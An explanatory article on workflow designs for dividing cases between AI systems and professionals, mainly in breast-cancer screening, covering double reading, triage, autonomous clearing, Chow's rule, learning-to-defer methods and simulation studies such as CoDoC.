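# Workflow designs for dividing cases between AI systems and professionals

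## Ways of dividing cases between an AI system and a professional

When an AI system and a trained professional can judge the same cases, someone has to divide the work between them. This comes up in radiology, where doctors look for disease on medical images, in insurance underwriting, where a company decides whom to insure and at what price, and in fraud detection, where analysts check suspicious payments and claims. A workflow design is a set of rules for which cases the professional sees, when they see the AI's output, and who decides if the two disagree.

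The same software can have very different effects under different workflows. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) assessed 17 workflows for one AI tool in one Scottish breast-screening service, most of them by simulation. Human workload rose by 6% under one workflow and fell by 44% under another.

### Breast screening and double reading

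Breast screening is a simple example of the problem. A screening programme invites women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two or three years. Nearly all the images are normal. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the English programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 for every 1,000 women.

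In most European programmes two professionals judge every mammogram separately, which is called double reading. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the Norwegian routine. Each radiologist gives each breast a score from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, the case goes to a consensus meeting to decide whether to call the woman back for further tests. In 2024, 7.2% of cases went to a meeting, 3.2% of women were recalled and 0.63% had cancer, so about four in five of the recalled women did not have cancer.

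British programmes call the deciding step arbitration. Some centres arbitrate only cases the readers disagree on, while others also arbitrate cases both readers want to recall. Arbitration reduces recalls. In the data from England behind *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, the first reader wanted to recall 3.90% of women who had attended before and the second reader 3.61%, but the final recall rate was 3.01%.

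Many programmes lack the staff for all this. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%. An AI system could take over some of the readings, though official advice is cautious. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading over single reading. They advise against replacing two readers with one reader and AI support, but in favour of giving AI support to two readers. They rate the certainty of the evidence for both pieces of advice on AI as very low.

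### Measures of accuracy

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the condition is present. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that a reader or a workflow catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly identifies as healthy. The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the programme calls back, whether or not they have cancer.

AI systems for screening usually produce a score, and the programme sets a threshold at which a case moves from one route to another. If a programme lowers the threshold for recall, it catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women. The software in the Scottish study came with four preset thresholds, ranging from the highest specificity to the highest sensitivity.

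An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screening test and before the next appointment. British guidance, *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, reports around 3 for every 1,000 women screened. Of every 100 interval cancers that screening units review, 80 follow a normal mammogram. Another 13 were visible but most readers would have missed them, and most readers would have caught the remaining 7.

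These later cancers have a large effect on sensitivity figures. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and counted interval cancers and cancers from the next screening round as cases that the first screen could have caught. Double reading by people had a sensitivity of 48.0% on that count, compared with 92.6% when only cancers found at the first screen were included. Two studies can therefore report very different sensitivities for equally skilled readers.

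### The main arrangements

When the AI is a *second reader*, the professional looks at every case and makes a full judgment before seeing the AI's output, and may then revise that judgment. When the AI is a *concurrent reader*, its output is on the screen from the start, often as marks on suspicious areas. The professional makes the final decision in both arrangements. Second reading keeps the first judgment free of the AI's influence, but it adds another look at the image. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* cites several studies in which concurrent reading was faster and slightly less accurate. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* lists a third method alongside these two, the *first reader*, in which the AI goes through the images first and the radiologist assesses the areas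 it has marked.

An *independent reader* is an AI system whose verdict counts as one of the readings of a case. Breast-screening researchers often call this a "second reader" too, because the AI replaces the second radiologist, so that term has two meanings in the literature. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies and found that in the most common design, a radiologist and the AI each judge every case, and a second radiologist or a consensus meeting settles their disagreements. In a simpler version without arbitration, the programme recalls any woman whom either the radiologist or the AI flags.

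The choice of who settles disagreements can undo much of what the AI adds. Warren and colleagues took past cases from two London centres, replaced the second reader with an AI system, and had pairs of professionals arbitrate afresh. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared as interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% with the AI and 5.9% with two human readers. The arbitrating pairs overruled most of the AI's correct flags. The arbitrators' caseload also rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall.

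An AI system can also serve as an independent third reader alongside two people. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and cases with the AI's highest risk score were added to those going to the consensus meeting. This adds work in the hope of catching more cancers. Another design saves work by using the AI as the second reader and bringing in a second person only when the AI disagrees with the first reader.

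*Triage* means using the AI's score to decide how soon a case is read, who reads it or how many people read it. A hospital may put scans with a suspected bleed at the top of the list. A screening programme may give low-risk cases one reader and high-risk cases two, as in the Swedish trial MASAI, where only the highest of ten risk scores led to double reading. People still read and decide every case. They may or may not see the score while they read. In MASAI, they saw the AI's marks on the higher-risk cases.

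Under *autonomous clearing*, the AI closes low-scoring cases as normal and no professional looks at them. Arbitration can't protect these cases because there is no second reader to disagree with the AI. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, this kind of rule would remove 20% to 70% of examinations. Some designs also let the AI recall the women with the highest scores, and pass only the cases in between to people. Passing a case to a person in this way is called deferral, and letting the AI decide only the cases on which it is confident is called selective automation. In a hybrid strategy described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the AI estimated its own uncertainty, decided 38% of examinations alone and left the rest to two radiologists.

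Insurers and banks use a similar arrangement called *straight-through processing*. Software handles applications, claims or alerts from start to finish, except for those that a rule refers to an underwriter, a claims handler or an analyst. That person sees only the referred cases and usually decides them. The firm chooses whether to include the AI's output in the file.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a programme screens 10,000 women by mammogram, and 70 of them have cancer. The AI scores 6,000 of the mammograms as low risk, including 3 from women with cancer. The other 67 women's mammograms are among the remaining 4,000. The comparison of the four arrangements below leaves out arbitration.

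| Arrangement | Human readings | Cancers at added risk of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading of every case | 20,000 | None |
| AI in place of one reader | 10,000 | 70, each with one human reading and one by the AI |
| One reader for low-risk cases, two for the rest | 14,000 | 3, each with one human reading |
| Autonomous clearing of low-risk cases, two readers for the rest | 8,000 | 3, with no human reading |

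Autonomous clearing saves the most readings and puts few cancers at risk, but no human checks those few. Replacing one reader with the AI exposes all 70 cancers to a smaller risk. This design misses an additional cancer if the remaining reader and the AI both miss it and the replaced reader would have caught it. The figure of 3 can't be used to estimate how often the AI would miss a cancer in that role, because the threshold for calling a case suspicious is much higher than the threshold for calling it low risk, and many cancers could fall between the two.

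The 3 low-risk cancers are an added loss only if people would have found them. Suppose that double reading would have found 60 of the 70 cancers, including 1 of the 3. Autonomous clearing then reduces the total from 60 to 59, because people would have missed the other 2 anyway. If double reading would have found all 3, the total falls to 57. Having one person read the low-risk cases makes the loss smaller, since it then includes only cancers that this reader misses and a second would have caught. In any of these designs, the AI may also offset the loss by helping people find some of the 10 cancers they would have missed.

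Researchers therefore need to know what people would have done with the cleared cases, and the answer depends on how they count cancers. If they use old records and count only the cancers that readers found at the time, every counted cancer with a low AI score is one that people caught, so all 3 look like losses. The count leaves out cancers that people missed, so the AI gets no credit for flagging them. If the researchers follow the women for some years, they also count the interval cancers. Going by the British review figures, human readers would have missed most of those too.

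Another common measure is negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who are free of cancer, which in the example is 5,997 out of 6,000, or 99.95%. Nina Kottler of the US practice Radiology Partners, interviewed in *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025), considers AI more reliable for ruling out disease where disease is rare. Part of that reliability comes from the rarity alone. If a programme cleared 6,000 of the women at random, about 42 of them would have cancer and 99.3% would still be free of it. The share of all cancers that end up in the cleared group, 3 out of 70, is more informative.

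The number of readings is also only a rough measure of the work. Hovda and colleagues allowed 1 minute for a reading, 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for a consensus discussion and an hour for assessing a recalled woman. At those rates, double reading of the 10,000 mammograms takes about 333 hours, and replacing one reader with the AI saves 167. Each extra percentage point on the recall rate adds 100 hours, so a rise of 1.7 points would use up the saving. Hovda and colleagues similarly calculated that, in Norway, a rise in recalls from 3.2% to 5.5% would take more radiologist time than the AI saved.

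### Doing better and doing no worse

One of two common standards for judging a workflow is complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. This is possible because their errors only partly overlap. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) attributes many human errors to perception, fatigue and distraction, and many AI errors to unfamiliar data or missing context. In a simulation covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, a combined workflow had a sensitivity of 89.8%, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist and 84.6% for the software.

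Autonomous clearing does least harm when the AI misses the same cancers that human readers would have missed anyway. An AI system that makes different errors from a radiologist may therefore be a good choice as an extra reader but a worse one for clearing cases alone, even if its overall accuracy is the same.

Noninferiority is a more modest standard. A new workflow is noninferior if the data show, with a stated confidence, that it is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Warren and colleagues set the margin at 5 percentage points. With the AI in place of the second reader, sensitivity was 1.2 points higher, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher, so the workflow passed easily. However, 5 points of sensitivity on 70 cancers is 3.5 cancers, so a workflow that missed all 3 of the low-risk cancers in the example would still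 be within the margin.

Noninferiority to double reading also differs from complementarity, because the comparison is with two people and an arbitrator rather than one person. A radiologist and an AI system might do better together than either would alone and still do worse than the existing programme. For a programme with too few readers, equal accuracy with fewer reading hours might also be enough.

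### Rajpurkar and Topol's case for separate roles

In July 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, published an editorial in the journal *Radiology* in favour of giving AI and radiologists separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* sets out their three models:

- AI-first sequential: the AI does the opening part of the work, such as gathering the patient's history from electronic records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
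- Doctor-first sequential: the radiologist interprets the images, and the AI then does complementary tasks such as writing the report or recommending follow-up.
- Case allocation: the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the rest go to both.

The sequential models divide the stages of a single case, whereas case allocation divides the cases themselves. In the doctor-first model, the AI does a different task from the radiologist, rather than judging the image again as a second reader would. Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that Rajpurkar and Topol favoured case allocation and saw three forms of it emerging: using AI to rule out normal cases, setting the number of readers by risk, and allocating cases by complexity.

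Their reason for separating roles is that people find it hard to give an AI's output the right weight, and give it either too much (automation bias) or too little (automation neglect). "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar told RSNA. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 keynote in which he cited a randomised study of 227 radiologists where AI assistance did not improve accuracy on average. He proposed that the AI should read the cases on which it is confident and clinicians should read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure.

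Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, interprets such results differently. He told Orenstein that they point to a need to train clinicians to use AI well. If training can correct how much weight radiologists give AI output, the argument for having them work separately from AI is weaker.

Separate roles are also unlikely to remove the problem entirely. A radiologist who starts from an AI summary of the patient's records can trust that summary too much. Under autonomous clearing, the readers know that every case they see is one the AI did not clear. In the worked example, 1.7% of those cases are cancers, compared with 0.7% before, which could change how readily they recall a woman. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves expect the boundaries between their models to "often blur" in practice, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*,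 and they want pilot programmes to test the models in real clinics.

Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which develops software that checks a single scan for many conditions. He told Orenstein that the evidence on bias comes from studies of relatively narrow tools, and that broader systems like this "might completely change this equation" and make closer collaboration worthwhile.

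## The theory of when to hand a case to a person

The theory of referral began with machines that read printed characters. These machines could avoid errors by refusing to read characters that worn print had made ambiguous. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) gave a rule for when a machine should refuse. Researchers still start from Chow's rule when they ask which cases an AI system should decide and which should go to a person.

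### Chow's rule

Suppose referring any case to a person has the same cost, c, because someone has to handle it by hand. Under Chow's rule, the machine decides a case itself if the expected cost of its errors on that case is below c, and otherwise refers it.

The rule is simplest when there are two possible answers, such as disease or no disease, and every error counts as a loss of 1 and every referral as a loss of c. If the probability of disease is p, the machine's best guess is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. It should therefore answer "no disease" if p is below c, answer "disease" if p is above 1 − c, and refer everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, where five referrals are as bad as one error. The machine then decides alone when p is below 20% or above 80%. Applying the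 rule requires only knowing which side of each threshold p falls on, not its exact value. If c is 0.5 or more, the machine never refers, because even a random guess has an expected loss of only 0.5.

In medicine, the two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. Suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless recall, and a referral to a person is a tenth as bad as a needless recall. By the same reasoning, the AI should then clear a woman on its own only if her probability of cancer is below 0.1%, and recall her on its own only if it is above 90%. The cases in between need a person, and that range is far from symmetrical around 50%.

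These costs are often hard to state, since a radiologist's minutes and a missed cancer have no common unit. An organisation may find it easier to set a maximum error rate for the automated cases and automate as many as it can within that limit. It could also fix the share of cases to automate and minimise the errors among them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both aims lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The organisation automates cases whose expected error is below a threshold, and only the threshold changes. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known.

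### Referral to a person who also makes errors

A fixed penalty for referral implies that the person is equally good at every case. But a scan that is hard for the AI may also be hard for the radiologist.

An AI score is calibrated if it matches the real frequencies, so that 30% of the cases that score 30% have the disease. If a calibrated AI puts the probability of disease at x, its accuracy on such cases is max(x, 1 − x). At a score of 30%, it answers "no disease" and is right 70% of the time. V(x) is the person's accuracy on the same cases, and k is the cost of the person's time as a fraction of the cost of an error. The case should go to the person only if V(x) − k is greater than max(x, 1 − x).

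In an invented example, an AI system and a doctor can each judge 1,000 scans. The AI is unsure about 200 of them, and on these it is right 70% of the time and the doctor 60%. It is confident about the other 800, 100 of which come from an older scanner. On those 100, the AI is right 88% of the time and the doctor 96%. On the remaining 700, the AI is right 96% of the time and the doctor 92%. The table gives the overall accuracy of five ways to divide the work, first with these figures and then with the AI's and the doctor's accuracy on the unsure cases swapped.

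| Cases the doctor decides | AI 70%, doctor 60% on unsure cases | AI 60%, doctor 70% on unsure cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| All 1,000 | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| The 200 unsure cases | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| The 100 from the older scanner | 90.8% | 88.8% |
| Both groups | 88.8% | 90.8% |

With the original figures, referring the cases the AI is unsure about takes 200 readings and lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%. The doctor is more useful on the older scanner's images, but the AI is confident about those. With the figures reversed, referring the unsure cases raises accuracy to 90%, which is better than the AI or the doctor alone. The AI's confidence is the same in both versions, so a rule based only on confidence would refer the same cases whether that raises or lowers accuracy.

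In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) showed that the best possible gain from routing, compared with using the AI for everything, is the share of cases on which the person is more accurate multiplied by the person's average margin on those cases. With the original figures, that is 10% of cases times 8 points, or 0.8 points. If the AI is at least as accurate as the person on every kind of case, routing can't improve on the AI alone.

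### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training an AI system with the person's errors in view, and called this learning to defer. The system has a predictor, which gives an answer, and a router, which either lets that answer stand or passes the case on. Training minimises the total loss of the whole arrangement:

L = Σ [(1 − s) × (loss of the AI's answer) + s × (loss of the person's answer)]

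Here s is 1 if the router passes the case to the person and 0 if it doesn't. Chow's approach replaces the person's loss with a constant, and Madras and colleagues proved that this approach is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case. They give the example of melanomas that lack pigment. An AI system may correctly predict that it will detect these poorly, but it should still decide if the doctor would do even worse. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased system should pass fewer of that group's cases to the doctor.

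*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best rule for when all errors are equally bad. The router defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI's top answer. To learn this rule, a single network is trained to choose among the possible diagnoses and one extra answer, "defer". The training data must include the person's decisions on a sample of cases, along with the correct answers.

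A simpler method is to train the predictor alone, train a separate model to estimate how often the person is right, and compare the two. This also takes the person's errors into account, but the predictor can't specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients and a predictor too simple to fit both. If the expert is perfect on the larger group, the predictor should fit the smaller one. A predictor trained alone is fitted to all the patients, so it may do badly on both groups.

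In simulations of this kind, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than the separate method. On a set of small photographs, with a simulated expert and only 2,000 training images, joint training was 70.1% accurate, compared with 62.3% for the separate method. Joint training can also send more cases to people. In a test that used real people's labels for such photographs, the simulated annotator alone was 95.2% accurate. Joint training reached 96.3% and sent 48% of the images to the annotator, while the separate method reached 95.1% and sent 21%.

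Higher overall accuracy doesn't guarantee fairer decisions. Mozannar and Sontag also tested the separate method on detecting offensive tweets and measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the AI alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups, but 0.45 for the two together.

All these methods assume that the person's error rates stay the same once routing begins. That may not hold in screening, where letting the AI clear cases on its own raises the share of cancers among the cases that readers still see.

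### Calibration and what the router can see

Routing rules compare probabilities, so errors in the probabilities lead to bad referrals. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

A less demanding requirement is that accuracy should rise with confidence. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) studies systems that act on every case above a confidence threshold and leave the rest to a fallback, such as manual review. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the automated cases if, and only if, there are no "inversion zones", which are ranges of scores where the system is more accurate than it is on all the higher-scoring cases taken together. An organisation can look for these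 zones by sorting past cases into bands of confidence and checking the accuracy of each. Passing this check isn't enough for routing, because a system can rank cases correctly and still be overconfident. If it were right on only 75% of the cases it scored at 90%, anyone who compared its scores with a doctor's accuracy would refer too few cases to the doctor.

Doku tested such a gate on 10,000 hospital records. The software had to assign each patient to one of 12 care pathways so that an insurer could approve treatment in advance. It chose the right pathway for 35% of all the records. Accuracy rose with the confidence threshold, to 86% on the 8% of records with the highest confidence and 99% on the top 0.9%. The gate worked as intended, but the strictest setting left more than 99% of the records to people.

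The gate failed on film ratings when people's tastes changed over time. The confidence score was based on the number of past ratings for a user and a film. Setting aside the least certain 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021, but setting aside 25% increased it to 1.035. The system had plenty of data on some users, but the data were out of date. Disagreement among five versions of the model was a better signal. Setting aside the 25% of predictions with the most disagreement reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001. A hospital that changes its scanners or starts to see different patients could have the same problem.

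The router's estimates of the person's accuracy also have to be detailed enough. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the AI and the person are each calibrated over some grouping of cases, coarse or fine. It proves that a calibrated router makes the best choices only if its own grouping separates the cases where the person is better from the cases where the AI is better. As the person's expertise becomes more specific, the router needs a finer grouping. If the expertise is specific enough, the router would have to know almost everything the person knows, and the person might no longer be needed.

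People often have information that the router lacks, such as what a patient said during the visit. Suppose a group of cases looks identical to the router. In half of them the doctor knows something useful and is 95% accurate, and in the other half the doctor is 60% accurate. The AI is 80% accurate in both halves. Because the doctor averages 77.5%, the router gives every case to the AI, for an overall accuracy of 80%. A router that could tell the two halves apart would reach 87.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that no amount of training removes this kind of loss while the information stays hidden from the router. Workflows in which the person and the AI both judge every case have an advantage here because the final decision can draw on what the person knows, but they save less of the person's time.

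### Limited human capacity

A referral rule may send people more cases than they can read. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) deals with organisations that can't put a price on a referral but know how fast their staff can process cases. If the staff are equally accurate on every case, the best rule is to refer the cases with the highest expected AI error until the staff are fully occupied.

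When the person's accuracy varies across cases and they can read only some of them, Wu and colleagues proved that the best policy gives them the cases where their accuracy exceeds the AI's by the most. In the example above with the figures reversed, a doctor with time for 100 scans should read only unsure cases, where each reading adds 0.10 correct decisions on average. A doctor with more time should move on to the older scanner's images, where each reading adds 0.08, only after finishing all 200 unsure cases. The value of one more reading is called the shadow price of capacity, and a manager could compare it with the cost of hiring another reader.

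Their model treats capacity as a quota rather than an upper limit, so the person must receive a fixed share of cases even if the AI is better at all of them. The best policy then gives the person the cases where the AI's lead is smallest. Quotas can lower accuracy, and in the experiments the combination did not always beat both of its members. It did beat both in a medical imaging test with two AI classifiers trained at different hospitals, when each took half the cases.

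Wu and colleagues also wanted the policy to learn during use. They assumed that the correct answer is known as soon as each case is decided, but in breast screening an interval cancer may take years to appear. Their experiments counted all errors equally, which would be unsuitable for screening.

A person can also review only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate about 3,400 scientific papers on ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, and then added human ratings for only some of the aspects. This predicted the final review score about as well as full human review did, with 20% to 30% of the human input. In the simplest version of their method, a human rating is worth obtaining if the aspect strongly influences the final score and the AI's ratings leave much uncertainty about that aspect. The method treats human ratings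 as correct, so it can't show whether the AI was right where the two differed.

### Limits on combining two judgments

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules that turn well-calibrated probabilities from a person and an AI into a yes-or-no answer, without any information about how the two judges' errors are related. They proved that any such rule that never does worse than the less accurate judge must essentially follow the same judge every time. All other rules, including averaging and trusting the more confident judge, will do worse than both judges in some settings.

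The following invented figures for 100 patients show how this can happen.

| Patients | AI's probability of disease | Doctor's probability of disease | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 80% | 50 |
| 25 | 80% | 40% | 10 |
| 25 | 40% | 80% | 10 |

Both judges are calibrated. The AI gives 75 patients a probability of 80%, and 60 of them have the disease. It gives the other 25 a probability of 40%, and 10 of them have it. The same is true of the doctor, and each judge alone is right about 75 of the 100 patients. Every patient gets 80% from at least one judge, so trusting the more confident judge means answering "disease" for everyone, which is right for only 70. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. Both methods do worse because a score of 80% is accurate across all the patients who receive it, but not among those on whom the other judge disagrees.

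A hospital with records of both judges' verdicts and the patients' outcomes could see that most patients in the disputed groups are healthy. If it answered "no disease" whenever the judges disagreed, it would classify 80 patients correctly, more than either judge alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing complementarity requires either such data or independent errors, and nobody can assume independence when a doctor and an AI system look at the same image. The data is harder to collect when an AI system clears cases on its own, because no person judges those cases.

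The theorem has one exception. If a calibrated judge is certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, following that judge is always safe. A probability of 95% isn't enough for this guarantee. The exception suggests a workflow in which one party makes the decisions and the other only overrides obvious mistakes. The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a reasonable rule fails in practice.

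How much a second opinion adds depends on whether it draws on new information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two, it is 83.1% if the errors are independent. If the doctor and the AI always flagged the same people, the probability would stay at 6.5% after the second flag.

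Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Their model assumes that the person treats the AI's opinion as independent and so counts the shared evidence twice. Someone who allowed for the overlap perfectly could never be worse off for seeing the AI's output. When overlap is low, the person in the model still benefits from the AI's help. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. When it is high, the best option is always either the person alone or the AI alone.

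These results assume normally distributed information and a penalty that grows with the square of the error, so the boundaries between the three situations may not hold for yes-or-no diagnoses. The model also assumes that people never get better at using the AI, so as the AI improves, it eventually does best alone at every level of overlap. If people learned to allow for the evidence they share with the AI, working together would remain the better choice for longer.

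## Simulations that route past cases by AI confidence

Screening programmes keep old images, the readers' verdicts and often a record of which women later developed cancer. Researchers can use these records to test a routing rule without changing anyone's care. They run the AI on the old images and apply the rule to its scores. They use the reader's original verdict for cases the rule sends to a person, and the AI's verdict for the rest. They then count the cancers found, the recalls and the human readings, and compare them with the original totals.

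Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, simulated using AI to clear low-risk cases among 9,581 Swedish examinations, which included 68 cancers found at screening and 187 false alarms. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Clearing scores of 1 and 2 would have removed 19% of the examinations, including 10 of the false alarms and none of the cancers. Clearing scores up to 5 would have removed 53% of the examinations, including 7 of the cancers.

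When a rule only clears cases, the simulation can't show more cancers found or more recalls than in the original programme, because the rule cancels some of the readers' recalls and adds none. A simulated gain in detection is possible only if the AI can also recall women or send them to arbitration.

### Decision referral in German screening

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a workflow they called decision referral. The AI cleared examinations that it confidently rated normal, recalled women whose examinations it confidently rated suspicious, and left the rest to a radiologist. AuntMinnie reported that the data came from nearly 1.2 million mammograms at eight German sites. Leibig and colleagues fixed both confidence thresholds in advance and kept two of the sites for an external test with 82,851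 examinations.

In that test the AI decided 63% of the examinations. According to the counts Sossavi and colleagues give for their meta-analysis, decision referral found 2,508 cancers, compared with 2,439 for a radiologist alone. False alarms fell from 5,284 with the radiologist alone to 4,563 with decision referral. The combined workflow reached a sensitivity of 89.8% in this simulation, higher than that of the radiologist or the AI alone.

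Leibig and colleagues compared decision referral with a single reader, although the German programme uses two readers and a consensus conference. Their test also counted only cancers that the full programme had found, so the net gain of 69 cancers came from cases that a single reader missed and the programme caught. About 3.4% of the examinations in the test showed cancer, several times the usual rate in screening.

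Sossavi and colleagues also cite a later simulation by Fisches, Ball and colleagues that used nearly 1.9 million examinations from the UK, Germany and Sweden. In the simulation, applying decision referral to whole screening programmes raised cancer detection by 8.3% and cut workload by 84%.

The hybrid strategy in which the AI decided 38% of examinations alone used the entropy of the AI's average probability of cancer as its measure of uncertainty. This entropy is highest when the average is 50% and falls towards zero as the average approaches 0% or 100%. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* gives rates of 6.6 cancers detected and 23.7 recalls per 1,000 examinations for this strategy, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for double reading of every case.

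According to RSNA, cancer was slightly more common in the certain cases, which the AI kept, than in the uncertain ones (9.8 versus 8.6 per 1,000). The saving therefore depends on letting the AI both clear and recall women without a radiologist's agreement.

### How CoDoC learns which cases to defer

A routing rule can also take account of how well clinicians do at each AI score. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for this called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which works on top of an existing AI system. To train CoDoC, a hospital supplies the AI's score for each past case, the clinician's decision and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC doesn't need the images.

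CoDoC estimates how often the clinicians and the AI were each right at each level of the AI's score. Few cases share the same score, so it smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores. It also weighs missed disease against false alarms. The deferral region is the set of scores where the clinicians did better. New cases with those scores go to a clinician, and the AI decides the rest. CoDoC thus estimates the clinicians' accuracy at each score from records instead of assuming it is constant.

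Suppose a hospital has 500 past cases with scores between 0.3 and 0.5, and 100 of these patients had the disease. The AI calls all 500 healthy and is right about 400. If the clinicians were right about 450, these scores belong in the deferral region. If they were right about only 380, the AI should keep the cases, even though its scores are far from certain. This example counts all errors equally.

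Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on records from a British breast-screening programme. Compared with double reading and arbitration for everyone, it reduced false positives by 25% with no increase in missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. They also tested it on chest X-rays for tuberculosis with five commercial AI systems. For three of the five, false positives fell by 5% to 15% at the same rate of missed disease.

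The deferral region depends on the errors of one AI system and one group of clinicians. A hospital with different software or less experienced readers would need to learn a new region from its own records.

### A third route with AI guidance

CoDoC chooses between the AI and the clinician. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) added a third option, in which the router sends the case to a radiologist along with the AI's output. They aimed to show that output only where it helps. They trained only the router and left the AI unchanged.

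Sun and colleagues ran their main test on Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had judged with and without AI help. Up to ten radiologists read each image, but the group differed between images, so Sun and colleagues pooled the answers into one composite reader. The router chose a route for each of 14 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They repeated the test on two larger sets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR.

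| Accuracy | Collab-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Radiologist with AI on every case | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Best router with two routes | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Best router with three routes | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, the best router with three routes sent 38% of the cases to people. With two routes, the best router did no better than the AI alone, which Sun and colleagues think may be due to overfitting on a small dataset. The 97.5% figure is the best result from 40 combinations of router type and inputs, so it may be somewhat optimistic. The two larger datasets had no real readings with AI help. Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI and the assisted radiologists by changing correct answers at rates they chose, so the results partly reflect those rates.

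A router that received only the name of the finding, with no image or AI score, also reached 97.5% on Collab-CXR. It has to send every X-ray the same way for a given finding, so the gain came from learning which kind of reader was best at each finding, not from recognising difficult images. The saving in radiologists' time may also be smaller than it looks, because a radiologist still has to open the image if the router defers even one of the 14 findings on an X-ray.

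### Different places for the AI in a screening programme

*AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) compared three uses of one AI system on 249,402 past mammograms from Denmark. The thresholds for each use were set to remove about half of the human readings. The table gives the change from standard double reading, in percentage points.

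| Use of the AI | Sensitivity | Share of cases going to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| In place of the first reader | No clear difference | +0.99 |
| In place of the second reader | −1.58 | +1.22 |
| In place of both readers for the lowest- and highest-risk cases | +1.33 | −0.88 |

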